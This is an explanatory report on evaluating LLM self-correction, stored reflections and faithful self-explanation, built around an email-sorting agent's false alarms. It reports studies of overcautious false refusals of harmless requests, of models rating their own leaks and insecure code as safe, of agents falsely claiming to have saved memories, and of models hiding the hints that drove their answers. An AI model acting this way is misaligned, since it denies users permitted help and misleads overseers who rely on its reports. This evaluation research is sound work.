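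Even a clear gain may come from the loop's extra computation rather than from the critique. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time on a two-way question, the majority answer from three independent attempts is right 65% of the time. Stav and colleagues compared the loop only with the model's first answer, not with an equal number of fresh attempts, the control that reversed Verma's result.

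To isolate the critique, the tester can compare the full loop with four other versions.

| Version | What the sorter does | What a better result from the full loop would show |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Judges the message once, using as many tokens as the loop | The loop is a better use of the tokens than one long attempt |
| Resampling | Judges the message several times in fresh contexts, and the majority verdict counts | The loop beats repeated attempts |
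| Critique of another answer | Revises its verdict after reading a critique it wrote about a different message | The critique has to fit the verdict |
| Critique withheld | Writes a critique, which the tester deletes before asking for the final verdict | The text of the critique matters, beyond the request to reconsider |

*Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a resampling baseline of this kind, comparing the majority of four answers with a loop of up to three revisions. A critique of another answer can serve as placebo text, but it should come from a message with the same first verdict and be about as long as the critique it replaces. If the sorter does just as well with its critique withheld, the operator can save tokens by asking it to reconsider without writing one.

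### Changing what a reflection emphasises

A tester can also keep the review loop and change what the critiques focus on. In *ReBeCA*, Yan, Qu and colleagues (2026) first analysed critiques that four small Qwen3 models wrote over several rounds of revision, looking for features that consistently predicted a correct final answer across different sets of mathematics problems. Two features stood out, emphasis on clarity and organisation in the second round and emphasis on specificity in the fourth.

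This pattern could arise because easier problems get clearer critiques, so the researchers also ran an experiment on 50 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Each model went through five rounds of critique and revision, and in some runs the researchers prompted it to emphasise one or both features in the relevant round. The table shows how many of the 50 final answers were correct.

| Emphasis | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | Total of 200 |
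|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 1 | 12 | 19 | 21 | 53 |
| Clarity in round 2 | 1 | 14 | 26 | 23 | 64 |
| Specificity in round 4 | 1 | 10 | 32 | 21 | 64 |
| Both | 0 | 9 | 19 | 23 | 51 |

The differences between the four conditions were statistically significant (p = 0.013), which is evidence that the content of a reflection can affect the final answer. However, most of the gain came from the model with 4 billion parameters. It accounted for 7 of the 11 extra correct answers when the instructions emphasized clarity. When they emphasized specificity, it gained 13 while the other three models together lost 2. Combining the two instructions removed the gain. The researchers tried each emphasis in only one round, so the results can't show that the timing mattered, and they acknowledge that the instructions may have changed other aspects of the text. Adding "be specific" to the sorter's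 review prompt might help, but the operator would have to test it on the sorter's own model.

### Turning reflection up or down inside the model

The effect of the amount of reflection on accuracy is hard to study by observation, because harder questions lead to both more reflection and more errors. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 was correct less often when a larger share of its reasoning steps were reflections, but this doesn't show that reflection caused the errors. The model's next-token probabilities were also more spread out just before it reflected, which suggests that uncertainty prompts reflection. Similarly, a sorter that often doubts itself may be handling difficult messages.

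To find the effect of reflection, the researchers changed its frequency on the same questions by steering the model's activations. They computed a reflection direction d as the average activation at the start of reflective steps minus the average at the start of other steps. During reasoning, they then changed the activation z at the start of each step:

z′ = z + λd

A negative λ suppresses reflection and a positive λ promotes it. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *From Emergence to Control*, taking the direction from the tokens just before the word "wait". The table shows accuracy and average length in tokens on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The results for QwQ-32B and the Llama model are from *ReflCtrl*, and those for the other two models are from *From Emergence to Control*.

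| Model | Less reflection | Unchanged | More reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 92.7%, 2,993 | 93.1%, 3,786 | 93.1%, 5,029 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 82.1%, 2,738 | 86.0%, 4,001 | 86.9%, 6,018 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 91.2%, 2,439 | 92.7%, 3,585 | 93.5%, 8,959 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | not reported | 44.8%, 1,294 | 56.8%, 2,671 |

Much of the reflection seems redundant in models that already reason at length. QwQ-32B's score fell by only 0.3 percentage points when its reasoning became 21% shorter, and it barely rose with added reflection. Reducing reflection lowered the smaller Llama model's score by nearly four points. Qwen2.5, which had no training in extended reasoning, gained 12 points when reflection was added.

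Length alone doesn't explain Qwen2.5's gain. When Zhu and colleagues forced it to continue by adding "wait" to the end of short answers, it wrote 3,986 tokens but reached only 46.0% accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding "wait" lowered accuracy from 44.0% to 40.1%, while steering raised it to 57.7%. But steering may have done more than increase reflection, such as making the models write out more of their working. Steering also gave Qwen2.5 no benefit on a set of graduate-level science questions.

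Steering had a clear effect here, but it had almost no effect on which direction the model chose in Okcu and colleagues' grid world. The two findings are compatible because steering can make a model more likely to reconsider without determining what it concludes. Steering also doesn't control what a reflection is about, so these studies can't show whether a reflection about assuming threats would help the sorter.

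### Asking a model to correct a named bias

The sorter's confession names a bias, which is more specific than a general request to check for errors. The closest large test of a review for a named bias is *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which models acted as judges and chose the better of two answers. It tested three models for seven biases, such as favouring the longer answer or the one with made-up academic citations. In one condition, the prompt warned the judge about the bias in advance. In another, the judge chose an answer, analysed whether the named bias had influenced its choice, and then chose again.

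| Bias and judge | No intervention | Warning in advance | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers, Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Made-up citations, Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Made-up citations, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Order of answers, gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% |

The last row shows how often the judge made the same choice after the answers swapped places, and the other rows show accuracy. A review that named the bias worked better than a plain warning instruction in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and bias. But the review also used more computation, and there was no resampling control, so some of its advantage may have come from the second attempt.

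The warning worked better than the review against made-up citations in all three models. Claude initially got 106 of these 500 cases wrong; the review fixed 28 and the warning fixed 62. Typically, Claude's critique recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still declared the original judgement unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. A review can therefore identify the relevant facts and still fail because the model draws the wrong conclusion from them. The sorter might similarly notice that a sender is a known colleague and still defend its verdict.

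In these reviews, the researchers told the judge which bias to look for. When they asked Claude only whether "any systematic bias" had influenced its choice, the review raised the score by an average of 1.8 percentage points across the seven biases, compared with 3.1 when the prompt named the bias. For longer answers, the general question raised the score by only 0.8 points, compared with 4.6. An operator who has identified the sorter's bias by testing should name it in the review prompt, since the sorter may not find it alone.

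Other studies found less benefit from general instructions. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), telling one model to be neutral and unbiased did not reduce its preference for itself over a rival. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several prompting methods for reducing social bias, including some that ask the model to reflect or explain first, and none worked consistently across models. *Self-Debias* (2026) found that performance was much worse with generic prompts to correct a whole response than with no correction.

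### Whether the correction goes too far

Yin and colleagues found that Claude's review of the cases with made-up citations never turned a right choice into a wrong one. But this is a weak test of overcorrection because only the wrong answers had made-up citations, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. To detect overcorrection, a test also needs cases where the right answer has the feature that triggers the bias. For the sorter, these are alarming messages that really are attacks.

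A model answering survey questions can err in either direction, by being more or less benevolent than people are. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer as particular people would. On average, the models gave kinder and more socially approved answers than real respondents did. The researchers then showed three models their own answers, asked whether each answer reflected the person's background "or your own preference?", and invited them to revise.

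On average, the revised answers moved only part of the way toward the human ones. The models were never asked to revise without also being asked about their own preference, so the improvement might not have required them to consider their bias. That question also suggested what the fault was.

The researchers had more success with a correction that doesn't ask the model to judge itself. They got the model's probabilities for each answer a twice, once as the person and once as an unspecified survey respondent, and divided the first by a power of the second:

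P*(a) ∝ P(a | person, question) / P(a | neutral, question)^α

With α at about 0.5, one model's answers were close to the human baseline in all six categories of benevolence. Raising α to 1 overcorrected, pushing several categories below the baseline. An operator can adjust α using known answers, but can't set the strength of a self-critique as precisely.

### Seeing threats in ambiguous situations

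These studies don't test whether a model can correct a tendency to read hostility into ambiguous messages. The nearest evidence comes from false refusals, in which a model rejects a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) prompted five small models to reason about each request before responding. Llama 3 8B answered 94% of the harmless requests, up from 86%, and Gemma 7B answered 68%, up from 52%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% or below.

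Those harmful requests may have been too obvious to reveal overcorrection, because a model can become more permissive and still refuse them. The benefit also depends on the prompt or the model. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested a different set of finetuned models, adding only "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, and found small, mixed changes. Neither study asked the models to name a bias.

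Some current models seem to err in the opposite direction from the sorter. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave people and models stories about an employee who either reports colleagues' misconduct or keeps quiet, then asked them to explain in their own words why the employee acted this way. People mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5–16.3% of answers, depending on the version. Gemma 4 12B did so in at most 1%, but the figure was 55–93% after the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge.

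A sorter built on a similar model might assume threats only because its instructions tell it to look for attacks. In that case, "I tend to assume threats" would describe its behaviour in this job, and the operator might get a better result by rewriting the instructions. If the statement is false, acting on it could make a sorter that already assumes good intent miss more attacks.

### Leniency toward actions in the model's own turn

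A model's review can also depend on where the answer appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of actions such as code changes. The action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation, in the model's own previous turn, or in the same turn as the rating. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn.

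Models were most lenient toward their own bad work, so their ratings became worse at separating good work from bad. The probability that GPT-5 rated a randomly chosen working change of its own above a randomly chosen faulty one was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the code was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same turn. In another test, models were up to five times as likely to approve insecure code when it was their own. The most extreme cases involved leaked documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

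Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point on the ten-point scale. Yin and colleagues found the same for judges, whose accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points when the prompt attributed the earlier choice to another model. The bias seems to depend on where the action appears in the conversation and, in the coding tests, on whether the model actually produced it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, it distinguished good from bad equally well in every position. The effect of position fits Tsui's finding that models correct fewer errors in their own turns, though Tsui used planted errors.

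An operator who wants the sorter to review a verdict should therefore paste the message and the verdict into a new conversation instead of asking a follow-up question. The operator should also test the review on the sorter's own verdicts, because a test on another model's mistakes could miss the leniency and make the review look more reliable than it will be in use.

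## Storing reflections for later attempts

A review can correct only the verdict under review. For the sorter to do better next week, something it writes after a mistake has to be saved and included in a later prompt. Many agent designs therefore store reflections, which are self-reports that an agent writes after it fails, to guide later attempts.

### Reflexion as an algorithm

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, set out the design that much of the later work builds on. It runs as a loop:

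1. The agent attempts the task, at first with an empty memory.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. Depending on the task, the evaluator is a comparison with the known answer, a hand-written rule, a set of tests or another call to a model.
3. If the attempt failed, the model reads the record of the attempt, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection.
4. The harness adds the reflection to the memory and drops the oldest one when the memory is full. The limit is usually one to three reflections.
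5. The harness resets the task and puts the whole memory into the prompt for the next attempt.

In symbols, with task x, memory m, attempt τ, score s and reflection r:

τₜ ~ p_θ(τ | x, mₜ)

rₜ ~ p_θ(r | τₜ, sₜ, mₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = the last Ω entries of (mₜ, rₜ)

The weights θ never change, so a reflection can affect the next attempt only through m. As the second line shows, the model writes each reflection with the earlier ones in its input, so it can repeat a wrong diagnosis even after the original has dropped out of memory.

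In one of the paper's examples, an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household, had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picked up a mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, it concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and switched on the lamp. The diagnosis looks wrong, because the agent again took the mug first and succeeded. The useful part of the reflection was probably the lamp's location, though a fresh attempt might have worked without the reflection.

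With reflections, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of retries. An agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished 22 percentage points behind, so extra attempts alone don't explain the result. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%. On 100 questions that required facts from several articles, the agent scored 8 points higher when it saw a reflection along with its last attempt than when it saw only the attempt.

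Reflections without good feedback made results worse. The table shows GPT-4's results on 50 hard Rust programming problems, with and without tests that the model wrote and ran itself.

| | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Without reflections** | 60% | 60% |
| **With reflections** | 52% | 68% |

Each problem is worth two points, so the full design solved only four more problems than GPT-4 alone. Without tests, the agent couldn't tell which programs already worked and damaged some of them. Bad tests also caused trouble on another set of Python problems, where 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval. Reflexion scored 77% on that set, below GPT-4's 80%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving.

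### From single reflections to shared rules

A Reflexion memory covers one task. The agent in *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead builds up rules for tasks it has not yet seen. It first works through training tasks with Reflexion-style retries and records every attempt. GPT-4 then reads either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or several successes at different tasks, and revises a shared list of rules. Each new rule starts with a count of two. GPT-4 can raise the count by editing the rule or voting for it, and lower it by voting against it. The program deletes the rule when its count reaches zero. If a group of sorters shared such a list, the rule "look up the sender before judging a message" would start at two, and two votes against it would delete it.

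At test time, the agent gets a single attempt at each task, with all the rules and the records of similar past successes in its prompt. It solved 59% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 40% for an agent with neither. On HotpotQA, where questions draw on several articles, it scored 39%, compared with 28%. When each was used alone, the rules helped more than the records on HotpotQA but less on ALFWorld.

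ExpeL derives its rules from the attempts themselves, and the reflections mainly help the agent collect successes. When the researchers also gave GPT-4 the reflections to derive rules from, the HotpotQA score fell from 39% to 29%, almost the same as with no memory. They suspect that invented details in the reflections misled GPT-4. An operator who wants shared rules for several sorters should probably derive them from logged verdicts and outcomes rather than the sorters' self-reports, especially since every sorter would read a false rule.

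### How much comes from knowing the answer

The content of a reflection matters as well as its presence. In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) asked nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 answered 214 of them wrongly. After each wrong answer, the model saw the correct one and wrote a reflection with several parts: an explanation of the error, keywords for it, a worked solution, instructions for the problem and general advice. A program then blanked out the letter and text of the answers, and the model tried again with one of these parts in its prompt.

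| What GPT-4 saw before its second attempt | Final accuracy | Share of errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Only that its answer was wrong | 82.7% | 19% |
| Keywords | 83.2% | 21% |
| General advice | 84.0% | 25% |
| Instructions | 84.9% | 29% |
| Explanation of the error | 87.6% | 42% |
| Worked solution | 92.5% | 65% |
| Whole reflection with the answer left in | 97.1% | 86% |

The more a part revealed about the correct answer, the more it helped. A worked solution leads to the answer even with the final letter blanked out, an indirect leak that Renze and Guven acknowledge. General advice is closest to what the sorter could write without knowing the right verdict, and it added only 1.3 points to the gain from saying that the answer was wrong.

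Even that statement helps on a multiple-choice test. On a question with four options, a model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the rest would be right a third of the time, which is more often than GPT-4 was with general advice. The models also retried only the questions they had got wrong, so they could not replace a right answer with a wrong one, and a statistically significant improvement was almost inevitable.

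### Memories that repeat a mistake

An agent without access to the answer may store a false account and keep acting on it. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, call this memory confabulation. They examined public logs of Reflexion runs in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, had up to 15 attempts at each ALFWorld task. To find memories that had stopped changing, they defined the Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR):

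RRR = (reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections − 1)

A near copy has a similarity of at least 0.85 on a standard text comparison, which divides twice the number of matching characters by the total number of characters in both texts. Suppose that the sorter's memory contains four reflections:

| Reflection | Highest similarity to an earlier one | Near copy? |
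|---|---|---|
| "I assumed a threat. Next time I will check the sender." | None to compare | Not counted |
| "I assumed a threat. Next time I will check the sender first." | 0.95 | Yes |
| "The address was on the staff list. I should have looked there." | Below 0.85 | No |
| "I assumed a threat. Next time I will check the sender." | 1.00 | Yes |

The RRR is 2/3, or 0.67, so this memory is frozen by Dixit and colleagues' definition, which requires an RRR of 0.5 or more. Reflections with a high RRR can still be correct, because the sorter could be repeating a correct diagnosis that it fails to act on.

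Of the 50 ALFWorld tasks that led to at least one reflection, 16 had frozen memories. None of the 121 reflections in those memories named the object the task was about. Omitting the object doesn't make a reflection false, but some reflections described a different task. In one case, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

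### What happened without the memory

To find out whether the frozen memories did harm, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again and wiped the memory before every trial. The agent solved two of the tasks in one trial each, which had taken seven and eight trials in the original logs. It failed to solve the other 14 within ten trials, which the researchers attribute to the limits of the model.

The causal evidence therefore comes from only two tasks and one old model. The comparison is also between new runs and old logs, and frozen memories tend to come from long strings of failures, so regression to the mean would improve some of these results on a rerun. In addition, a Reflexion agent has no reflections on its first attempt, so if "one trial" means the first attempt, wiping the memory can't explain the agent's success.

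The paper's solved counts are inconsistent too. According to its text and the "Solved" row of its results table, the agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten trials with the ordinary memory. But the same table lists the number of trials needed to solve each task, and 12 of these numbers are ten or lower. These are probably real solves, because the agent could make 15 attempts and wrote a reflection after each failure, so a task with only two reflections most likely ended in success. In that case, the agent solved 10 of the 14 supposedly too-hard tasks within ten trials with its memory and none without it, which would suggest that memory helped. If the numbers are not real solves, the comparison with seven and eight trials also fails, because those two figures come from the same column.

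It is also hard to see how an agent that had written only about a tomato could then have finished the mug task. The study may have paired some memories with the wrong tasks, since it identified the target objects from file names. Comparing each reflection with the task text in its own log would settle this. Until someone makes that comparison, the finding that no reflection named the right object is a reason to inspect stored memories, but not a reliable estimate of how often they are wrong.

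### Specific feedback and failures extracted by program

An agent that gets only a pass-or-fail signal learns that a long attempt failed, but not which step went wrong. It has to guess, and it can't use the signal to rule out a bad guess. A failed unit test shows the input and the wrong output. In the same logs, 82% of WebShop memories and 32% of ALFWorld memories were frozen with pass-or-fail feedback, compared with 17% on HumanEval, where the agent saw test results. Only 23 HumanEval problems led to reflections, so the 15-point difference from ALFWorld has a margin of error of about 20 points. The tasks also differ in ways other than feedback.

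Dixit and colleagues then changed the feedback directly. They wrote a program that searched each failed ALFWorld attempt for actions that had returned "Nothing happens" and actions the agent kept repeating. The program added these and the task to the reflection prompt, in which the researchers also instructed the model not to invent its own interpretation. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. Much of the rise in correct naming may have occurred because the prompt restated the task and included an instruction to give exact object names.

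The agent solved three of the 16 tasks this way, one more than without any memory. In the additional task, the extracted failures seem to have stopped the agent from following an old search plan, and it found another lamp. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in all 142 of its ordinary reflections but solved only two tasks, so better reflections were not enough. To extract failures for the sorter, the harness would record "flagged message 14 without looking up the sender; the sender was on the staff list" instead of asking the sorter why it had failed.

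### Whether agents follow their stored lessons

An agent can also ignore a good reflection. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested this by changing the memories of four agent designs, including ExpeL. They emptied the records of past attempts, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also corrupted the condensed lessons, such as rules and summaries, swapped in irrelevant ones or replaced the text with meaningless symbols. They call this a test of faithfulness, but in this report's terms it tests whether the memory is effective.

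On most tasks, changing the records lowered performance considerably, while changing the lessons made little difference. ReasoningBank stores only lessons. Removing them lowered success on all four types of web task, but corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons and meaningless symbols worked about as well as the originals. The benefit therefore didn't seem to depend on what the lessons said, which a test comparing memory only with no memory would not have shown.

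The agents may still have used the lessons, because an average success rate can hide changes in individual tasks. Some lessons did have an effect, since the agents succeeded without them and failed with them. In most of Qwen3-32B's failures of this kind, the lesson led the agent to pursue a different goal. Gemini 2.5 Flash more often followed outdated assumptions about a page or stopped before checking.

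These findings are consistent with Reflexion's gains. A Reflexion agent retries the same task, so its reflection can include a specific fact, such as where a lamp is. The sorter's self-report, "I tend to assume threats", has to apply to messages the sorter has never seen, so it is more like the condensed lessons that agents often ignored.

### Histories that hide an error

A memory can also do harm by making an earlier mistake look fixed. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze 319 runs in which an agent filling in a plan had saved a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from copies of each run. The copies all kept the wrong value in the plan but had different histories in the context. The score is the share of up to three unfinished or wrong entries that the model got right.

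| History that the model read | Entries right |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.1% |
| With a neutral note added | 50.6% |
| With a note that identified the error and gave the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The last two histories contained the same correct value. The entry looked finished in the rewritten one, which may have made the models less likely to check it. However, the note appeared as a user's message, while the rewritten action appeared as the agent's own, and this difference could explain part of the gap.

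A follow-up experiment tested the admission of error and the correction separately. A note with only the correct value raised the score by 11.7 points over the unchanged history, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that flagged the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect. In the main experiment, 11.6 points of the full note's 15.2-point advantage over the neutral note came from the entry it named. The sorter might therefore do better in its next session with the note "the payment reminder is genuine and still in quarantine" than with an admission that it assumes threats.

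The researchers also tested agents that had just tried to change a database. When the change had not happened, agents completed 28% of tasks after a message that reported success and 45% after one that reported failure. When the change had happened, they completed 49% after the success message and 38% after the failure message. Software should check where the message is before it shortens "flagged as an attack" to "handled" in the sorter's memory.

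### Promises that nothing records

Sometimes the reflection never reaches the memory. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out. "I'll remember this next time" is empty if the agent has no memory between sessions, and "I'll check again tomorrow" is empty if no program will start the agent tomorrow. A tester can identify an empty commitment from one reply and a list of the agent's capabilities, without waiting for the agent to break the promise.

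An agent with a memory tool can keep a promise to remember something, but only if it calls the tool before its turn ends. Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests to do or remember something later. Without tools, four small open-weight models made an empty promise or claimed an action they hadn't taken in 45.9% of responses. With a memory tool, they still claimed in 10.4% of responses to have saved a preference when they had written nothing. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses without tools, though it also judged the responses. Checks against human labels suggest that the judge was too strict, but the small models' failure rate without tools was still at least 31.5% after its likely false alarms were removed.

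Telling the small models what their runtime could not do reduced failures by 21 points when they had no tools, mostly because the models declined more often. It made no difference when they had a scheduling tool. A program that detected bad promises and had the model rewrite them worked better, but it only made the replies honest and did not make the agent save anything.

A later session must also open the file for the saved reflection to affect what the agent does. The benchmark checks only that the agent called a suitable tool, not what it wrote or whether a later session reads it.

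### Training instead of retrieval

Finetuning can put a lesson in a model's weights, so later sessions don't have to retrieve it. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) had nine models work in simulated environments with realistic tool failures, paired successful and failed attempts at the same task, and had another model turn the differences into recovery rules. They then returned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to the point just before an error and gave it the matching rule. If its new attempt succeeded, they stored the attempt, deleted the rule from the input and finetuned the model on the result. The model therefore generated the new actions y from p(y | h, k), where h is the history and k is the rule, but learned to produce them from p(y | h). Other training examples restarted the task or included a user's correction. After finetuning, they trained the model with reinforcement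 learning.

The trained model, Agent-Reflex, averaged 58.6 across five tests of tool use, compared with 40.2 for the original Qwen3-8B, 44.7 with Reflexion and 37.9 with ExpeL. Reflexion raised the score on one test from 26.2 to 34.5 but lowered it on another from 11.4 to 6.8. Removing the examples of recovery from an error reduced Agent-Reflex's scores on two tests with unreliable tools and users, from 45.9 to 41.3 and from 12.3 to 8.9, so those examples contributed to the gain.

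The comparison doesn't show that reflections work better when trained into the weights than when placed in a prompt, because Agent-Reflex also had far more practice and its training data included ordinary successes. The rules also weren't self-reports, since one model wrote them about the attempts of several others. Agent-Reflex learned from actions that a program had verified. A developer could collect such actions for the sorter too, without asking it to explain itself.

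### Checking a stored reflection in order

An operator can test the sorter's memory one step at a time, because a failure at any step makes the later ones irrelevant.

| Check | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Was it written? | Opens the memory file and compares it with what the sorter said it had saved |
| Was it retrieved? | Starts a new session and looks for the reflection in the prompt that the harness sent |
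| Was it relevant? | Checks that the lesson applies to the new message and still matches the state of the mailbox |
| Was it followed? | Swaps it for a reflection about another problem and compares the lookups and verdicts |
| Was it better than no memory? | Randomly assigns new sessions to the real memory, a placebo memory or an empty one |

Losses at each step compound. Suppose the sorter writes a reflection in 90% of cases, the harness retrieves 70% of those reflections, 80% of the retrieved reflections are relevant, and the sorter follows half of the relevant ones. Only about 25% of cases then pass all four checks (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5). If following a reflection cuts the false alarm rate from 40% to 22%, the average over all cases falls only to about 35.5%. The operator would need about 1,800 harmless messages per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, compared with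 about 100 if every case passed all four checks. Fixing retrieval first takes much less work than running the larger experiment.

For the last check, all the arms should run at the same time on the same version of the model. Each should include real attacks and the kinds of messages that the sorter already handles well, since a memory can also turn correct verdicts into wrong ones. If there is room, another arm should contain the raw log of the sorter's past mistakes with the correct verdicts, which may work better than anything the sorter wrote about them.

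## Testing whether a self-report names the real cause

A stored reflection can help even if its diagnosis is wrong, as probably happened with the mug and the desk lamp. But an operator who wants to stop the sorter's false alarms at their source has to know the real cause, and "I assumed a threat" may not be it.

### The counterfactual test

To test a stated cause, the tester changes only that cause and checks whether the behaviour changes. "I assumed a threat" doesn't name anything the tester can change, because it describes the sorter's state and would fit every message it flagged. So the tester asks what in the message led to the assumption. If the sorter cites the subject line's warning that the account would close today, the tester rewrites that line in neutral words and leaves everything else unchanged, including the sender and a link in the text.

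The sorter then judges each version, say 200 times, in fresh contexts that leave out the operator's correction and the self-report, since either could change the verdicts. If the sorter flags the original in 80% of runs and the reworded version in 76%, the difference is 4 points with a margin of error of about 8, so the wording had a small effect at most. If removing the link cuts the rate to 20%, the link was the main cause and the sorter's explanation left it out. The tester should also try an irrelevant edit, such as a new greeting, in case the sorter reacts to any change.

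Changing one feature at a time can miss causes that back each other up, as in these (invented) flag rates:

| | With the link | Without the link |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarming wording** | 80% | 78% |
| **Neutral wording** | 79% | 15% |

Removing either feature alone makes almost no difference, but removing both prevents most of the false alarms. If a sorter's explanation attributed the false alarms to the wording, it would be partly right, but a tester who changed only the wording would wrongly reject it.

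### Why the test needs both kinds of case

A sorter that always gives the same explanation will sometimes be right. Suppose the tester collects 100 flagged messages with alarming wording and finds that rewording them neutrally changes the verdict for 60. The table compares three invented sorters.

| Sorter | Blames the wording where it mattered (60 cases) | Blames the wording where it did not (40 cases) | Balanced accuracy |
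|---|---|---|---|
| Always blames the wording | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Never blames the wording | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Usually blames it only where it mattered | 48 | 8 | 80% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates:

½ × [P(named | mattered) + P(not named | did not matter)]

If the tester had used only the 60 cases where the wording mattered, the first sorter would have scored 100% and looked better than the third. The sorter may say "I assumed a threat" after any false alarm, so it would get credit for that explanation only if it gave a different one when the false alarm had a different cause, such as a misread date.

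### Hint tests

In a hint test, the researcher plants the cause in the prompt and so knows what a faithful explanation should mention. Turpin and colleagues popularised the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one of their tests, the first option was the correct answer to every multiple-choice example in the prompt. According to van Duijn and colleagues, models then followed this pattern on new questions but rarely mentioned it in their explanations.

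Models that reason at length have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models with planted hints about the answer. The models used the hints but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Qwen models tested in 2026 almost never acknowledged a hint when asked why they had chosen an answer, unless they had extra training.

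The usual measure is the share of hint-driven answers in which the model mentions the hint, but a tester can't tell from a single answer whether the hint drove it. If a model picks an option in 5% of runs without the hint and 30% with it, about one in six of the answers that match the hint would probably have occurred anyway, and a faithful model could omit the hint when explaining those. This correction is too small to explain why models so often fail to mention hints. Zaman and Srivastava found, by swapping reasoning text, that a hint can also influence an answer through reasoning that never mentions it, so an incomplete explanation may still contain steps that affected the answer.

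These results mean that a cause the sorter doesn't mention may still have contributed to the alarm. If the sorter attributes the alarm to its assumption of threats and doesn't mention links, the operator has learned very little about whether links set it off. Hint tests are also easier than the operator's problem, because a researcher who plants a hint already knows what to look for.

### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

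A tester can instead ask the model to produce the counterfactual by rewriting the input so that its own answer would change. The model gives answer f(x) to input x, and it has to write a new input x′ that leads to a target answer y′. The counterfactual is valid if f(x′) = y′, and minimal if no smaller edit to x would also lead to y′.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested validity in seven models, meaning whether a model that revises a problem to get a target answer then gives that answer. In one case, a model correctly answered that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed one starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The model then answered 26 to the new problem, for which the correct answer was 22.

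The researchers had each model judge its rewritten inputs twice, once in a fresh context and once in a context that still contained its first answer and the request for a rewrite. The table shows the percentage of valid counterfactuals for two of the models.

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B, fresh context | Llama 3.3 70B, same conversation | Mistral Small 24B, fresh context | Mistral Small 24B, same conversation |
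|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94 | 86 | 98 | 99 |
| Decisions about loans, treatment and so on | 90 | 77 | 84 | 90 |
| Income from census records | 67 | 99 | 53 | 99 |
| School mathematics | 13 | 61 | 0 | 86 |

The models did well where the rewrite was easy, such as turning a good review into a bad one. In mathematics they had to answer without written working, so many failures may reflect poor arithmetic rather than poor self-knowledge. The difference between contexts is more revealing. None of Mistral's mathematical counterfactuals was valid in a fresh context, but 86% appeared valid when the target number was still in the context. The earlier text had apparently changed the model's answers to match its prediction, so the prediction influenced the model's behaviour without being faithful. An operator who asks the sorter what would have changed its verdict should therefore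 test the answer in a new session.

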